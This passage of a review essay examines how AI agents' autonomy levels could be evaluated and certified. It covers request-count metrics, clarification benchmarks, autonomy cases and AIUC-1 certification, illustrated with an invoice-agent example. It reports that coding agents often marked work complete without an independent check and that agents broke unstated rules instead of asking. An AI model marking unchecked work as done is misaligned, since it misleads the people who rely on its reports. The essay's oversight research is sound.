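An invoice agent might ask the bookkeeper before every step, even though it could handle 95 percent of invoices correctly by itself. To run it alone, the evaluator has to switch off its approval gates or have a script approve everything. The agent then passes in the first round and gets L5, even though the bookkeeper who uses it will spend all day approving its steps. If the evaluator leaves the gates on and nobody answers, the agent fails because it keeps waiting for approval. It passes when the user starts approving, so it gets L4. That rating is closer to the bookkeeper's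 actual role, but the bookkeeper may really be an operator.

The opposite mistake seems more dangerous. Suppose another agent never asks anything and gets 55 percent of invoices right. Approvals or advice make no difference, because it never stops to receive them. It passes only when the user takes over most of the work, so the evaluator rates it L1. A company might conclude that the bookkeeper is in charge, when in normal use the agent would process invoices unattended and get almost half of them wrong.

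*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines autonomy as the most complex work an agent can complete above a chosen success rate. The assisted evaluation is closer to this definition than to Feng and colleagues' definition. The evaluation's result could still help a deployer decide how much supervision to provide. For example, if an agent passes only when a person acts as a consultant, it is a bad idea to deploy it with a person who acts only as an observer.

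The procedure also assumes that more help improves the score. In software engineering, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions. An agent might therefore fail every round, and Feng and colleagues don't say what level such an agent would have.

### Counting the agent's requests

Feng and colleagues' essay already contains a possible fix. Before describing their procedure, they write that an evaluation should measure how much involvement an agent *requests*, and Lassiter and Bent summarise the proposal in those terms. The user would wait to be asked, the agent would run as its deployer had configured it, and the evaluator would count its requests. The count would then be very different for the agent that asks before every step and the one that never asks.

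The closest attempt so far comes from Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*. They log an agent's tasks and calculate two rates. The initiative rate (IR) is the share of tasks that the agent created for itself, and the consultation rate (CR) is the share on which it consulted someone. A weighted average gives the autonomy score:

autonomy score = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR), where w₁ + w₂ = 1

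Suppose an invoice agent completes 40 tasks. The bookkeeper assigned 10 of them, the agent created the other 30, and it consulted the bookkeeper on 8. IR is 0.75 and CR is 0.20, so with equal weights the score is about 0.78. If the agent split its own 30 tasks into 70 and still consulted the bookkeeper on 8, the score would rise to 0.89, even though the bookkeeper would have answered the same questions.

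Trumpler and colleagues tried the score in the beer distribution game, a simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer try to keep enough stock without paying to store too much. An AI agent ran each company and could use a tool to consult its user. In each run, the researchers gave one company's agent instructions for one of the five roles and kept the other agents at L3. They ran each combination of company and role 12 times, for 240 runs in total.

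The scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.83, and most were near the top. Trumpler and colleagues acknowledge that this suggests limited sensitivity. They don't report the scores for each set of instructions, so readers can't tell whether agents with an "operator" scored lower than agents with an "observer". The simulated user approved every request, so no agent received a preference or had to respond to a refusal. Because a request for approval counts the same as a request for advice, the score can't distinguish an approver from a consultant.

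Other ways of counting give different results. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) proposes dividing the number of mandatory human gates by the number of consequential decisions. Splitting up routine work wouldn't affect this rate, but somebody would have to decide which decisions are consequential. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), a language model scores an agent's independence from its logs. Only unnecessary steering by the user lowers the score, so the agent isn't penalised for asking essential questions. An agent that asks whether to take the timber merchant's discount could therefore be fully autonomous on this measure but less autonomous on Trumpler and colleagues'.

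Counting requests would also fail for L1 agents, because an agent that waits silently for instructions may request nothing, just like an L5 agent. Trumpler and colleagues' initiative rate helps because user-assigned tasks lower the score. But a proper test would have to record who started each piece of work, what each request was for and whether the agent waited for an answer. The user would also have to try editing the agent's work, interrupting it and rejecting an action, since a role includes powers that the agent may never mention.

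### Experiments on when agents ask

Researchers have tested agents' requests for help more thoroughly than autonomy levels. They usually take a task that an agent can do, remove information it needs, and see whether the agent asks for it.

In the study by Trinh and colleagues described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 84.7 percent of the software engineering tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, but only 5.3 percent when it had to ask for what was missing. With T at 80 percent, this agent would pass if its user volunteered everything and fail if the user waited for questions. Feng and colleagues' proposal is unclear about which the user should do. They describe a user who helps "when requested", but also tell the user to become more involved in each round.

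Trinh and colleagues also score the quality of the questions, so that an agent can't do well by asking about everything. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent's questions uncover, and precision is the share of its questions that are relevant. The final score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. An agent that uncovered four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, four of them relevant, would have a recall of 80 percent, a precision of 8 percent and a score of 14.5 percent. This penalty is sensible because a bookkeeper asked 50 questions about one invoice would be better off doing the work alone.

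*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of request. Its 516 tasks use simulated versions of everyday apps such as Amazon and Spotify. In some tasks the instructions are ambiguous, in some the request is impossible, and in others the agent should get approval, for instance because a price has risen. A language model plays the user, with a fixed set of answers, and deflects other questions, for example by telling the agent to decide for itself.

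GPT-5.5 completed 12.8 percent of the tasks when the user refused to give any information, and 78.1 percent when it had all the user's answers from the start. When it had to ask, it scored 41.8 percent on a slightly stricter measure, which also required it to ask every necessary question. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in dealing with the user. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, scored 48.6 percent. The same model scored 27.3 percent when the software around it made it call the apps' functions directly instead of writing code.

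*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of the surrounding software most clearly. It tested five models in four "harnesses", another name for orchestration code. Each of its 48 tasks had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the rules were ambiguous or missing. It tested every combination three times, for 20,160 runs in all.

On the incomplete versions, agents in the harness NullClaw asked for clarification in 26.6 percent of runs, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent for agents in the other three harnesses. The choice of model made less difference. A company that kept the same model but changed the software around it could therefore find its agent consulting staff far more or far less often. However, most of the variation came from NullClaw, which may be unusual.

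Huang and colleagues also found that agents rarely asked when the rules were unclear. With the rules missing, they completed 77.5 percent of tasks and broke at least one of the intended rules every time. Agents can't be expected to follow rules they haven't been given, but a bookkeeper relies on the agent to ask when it might be about to break one. Nobody answered the questions that agents did ask, so the researchers used runs with complete information to estimate how much answers would have helped. Answers would have raised the success rate by about 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the rules were missing. This suggests that an invoice agent is more likely to ask what it should do with an invoice than whether it may pay a new account.

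The test conditions may also affect how often an agent asks. *LHAW* (2026) measures how often agents ask and varies how burdensome they take asking to be. An agent told that an expert is standing by might ask more than it would in an office where the bookkeeper is busy. Newer models have since surpassed those in all these experiments, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

None of these agents had a real person to ask. Language models answered for the user in Trinh and colleagues' and Chen and colleagues' experiments, and nobody answered in Huang and colleagues'. Simulated users make tests cheaper and easier to repeat. Chen and colleagues found only 4 errors in the 312 simulated replies they checked, although GPT-5.5's score ranged from 39.2 to 44.5 percent depending on which model played the user. But a simulated user reads every request and doesn't get bored. Anthropic's experiment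 did use people, and most of them approved a dangerous command. Testing the whole role would require an agent that chooses when to ask and a real person, who might not read the question.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates would come from an outside body, which could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company. The developer would give this body a working copy of the agent to test privately and an "autonomy case", a document arguing that the agent behaves at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run its own tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for changes to the agent or the case.

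Autonomy cases are modelled on safety cases, which use evidence to argue that a system is safe in a particular setting. The objective of a case for an L4 invoice agent might be to show that the agent never pays a new account without consent. The developer could argue that the payment tool enforces this, and support the argument with the tool's code and logs of attempted payments. The developer would also have to state the scope of the case, including the model, accounting system and types of payment it covers.

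It is difficult to prove that an agent goes "no higher" than a level. A hundred tests in which the agent asked for approval don't rule out a case in which it wouldn't, so evidence of an enforced gate is stronger than evidence that the agent asked. The assisted evaluation would make certification harder still, because a capable agent that passed without help would be rated L5, and its developer couldn't get an L4 certificate however strict the agent's approval gates were. A certifying body would need to test what the agent's design makes it do.

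A certificate needs renewing when an agent's tools or environment change, because the old tests may no longer apply. For example, they would not cover whether an invoice agent with new access to the supplier database asks before it changes bank details. Moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard might create new tasks for the agent and its user to divide. Feng and colleagues would allow a quicker review for minor changes. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a new harness should also require renewal. Developers change their agents so often that keeping certificates current could be a lot of work.

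Nobody appears to issue such certificates yet. The closest equivalent is a label in Accenture's marketplace for agents. *Certifying Agents* lists five levels with the same user roles, from operator to observer. But Accenture runs the marketplace, so the label isn't independent. *Certifying Agents* also treats the levels as "capability maturity" and associates the observer with "self-managing digital employees", which combines the two properties that Feng and colleagues tried to separate.

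Independent certificates for agents exist, but they cover things other than autonomy. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs the AIUC-1 standard. According to Schellman (2026), its first authorised auditor, the standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. AIUC tests agents in thousands of adversarial scenarios and issues the certificates, while Schellman collects audit evidence. AIUC retests the agents every quarter, a schedule that would also suit autonomy certificates.

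In May 2026, Fieldguide (2026) announced that its agents for audit firms had received the certificate. One of its founders listed human oversight as part of what was certified, but neither company's announcement mentions an autonomy level. A buyer would learn from the announcements that the agents had passed demanding tests, but not whether an accountant approves their work or only reads about it afterwards. AIUC also sells insurance for agents, and *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* cautions that the certificate's value will depend partly on whether its governance remains sound.

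More certification is coming. In October, the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, joined AIUC in offering a review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). NIST's work on agent standards focuses on identity, authorisation and security, according to *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (Mondaq).

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a certification scheme in which agents at higher autonomy levels would face more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. This seems wiser than using the same T for every level, because an agent that works alone has nobody to catch its mistakes.

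### Levels that an agent can lose

A certificate describes an agent on the day of its test, whereas the levels that Khan and Kumar K S (2026) propose for coding agents in *Soei* depend on a continuing record of the agent's work. At L1 a person approves the agent's edits, and at L2 the person reviews only work that lacks proof or is in dispute. At L4 the agent releases software by itself within a policy that a person has set. These levels don't match the five user roles, although they use some of the same labels. An agent would earn a level for one type of task by meeting targets, and would lose it automatically if its results got worse, for instance after a model upgrade.

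The targets are far from current practice. Khan and Kumar K S examined 45 sessions in which one developer used a coding agent. They estimate that 23.4 percent of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without an independent check after the last edit. Of the 322 to-do items that the agent marked complete after editing, 58 percent had no such check beforehand. Their proposed target for L3 is at most 5 percent.

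The system for granting and withdrawing levels doesn't exist yet. The prototype only observes, and it records that a check ran but not whether the code passed. It also can't detect when a developer tests the code by hand, so a person may have carefully reviewed some of the "unverified" work. The record could justify giving a person less to review, but it wouldn't show how well they had reviewed the work.

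### Running the agent or reading its code

Running an agent with a user takes a lot of time. In the invented example, three rounds of 100 invoices make 300 runs. If each took five minutes of the bookkeeper's time, the evaluation would take 25 hours, and the evaluator would have to repeat at least part of it if the model changed. Good test tasks also take time to make. Chen and colleagues spent about six hours designing, building and checking each of their variants.

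Testing with a dummy bank and invented suppliers removes the risk of sending real payments, but the evaluators would then have to show that the agent behaves the same way with real money.

Reading the code and running the agent cover different parts of the role. An assessor who reads the code can find a gate on payments to new accounts, even though a hundred ordinary test invoices might never trigger it. The assessor could therefore confirm that gate from the code, try it once or twice, and spend the remaining runs on discounts, disputed deliveries and other matters where the agent has to decide whether to ask.
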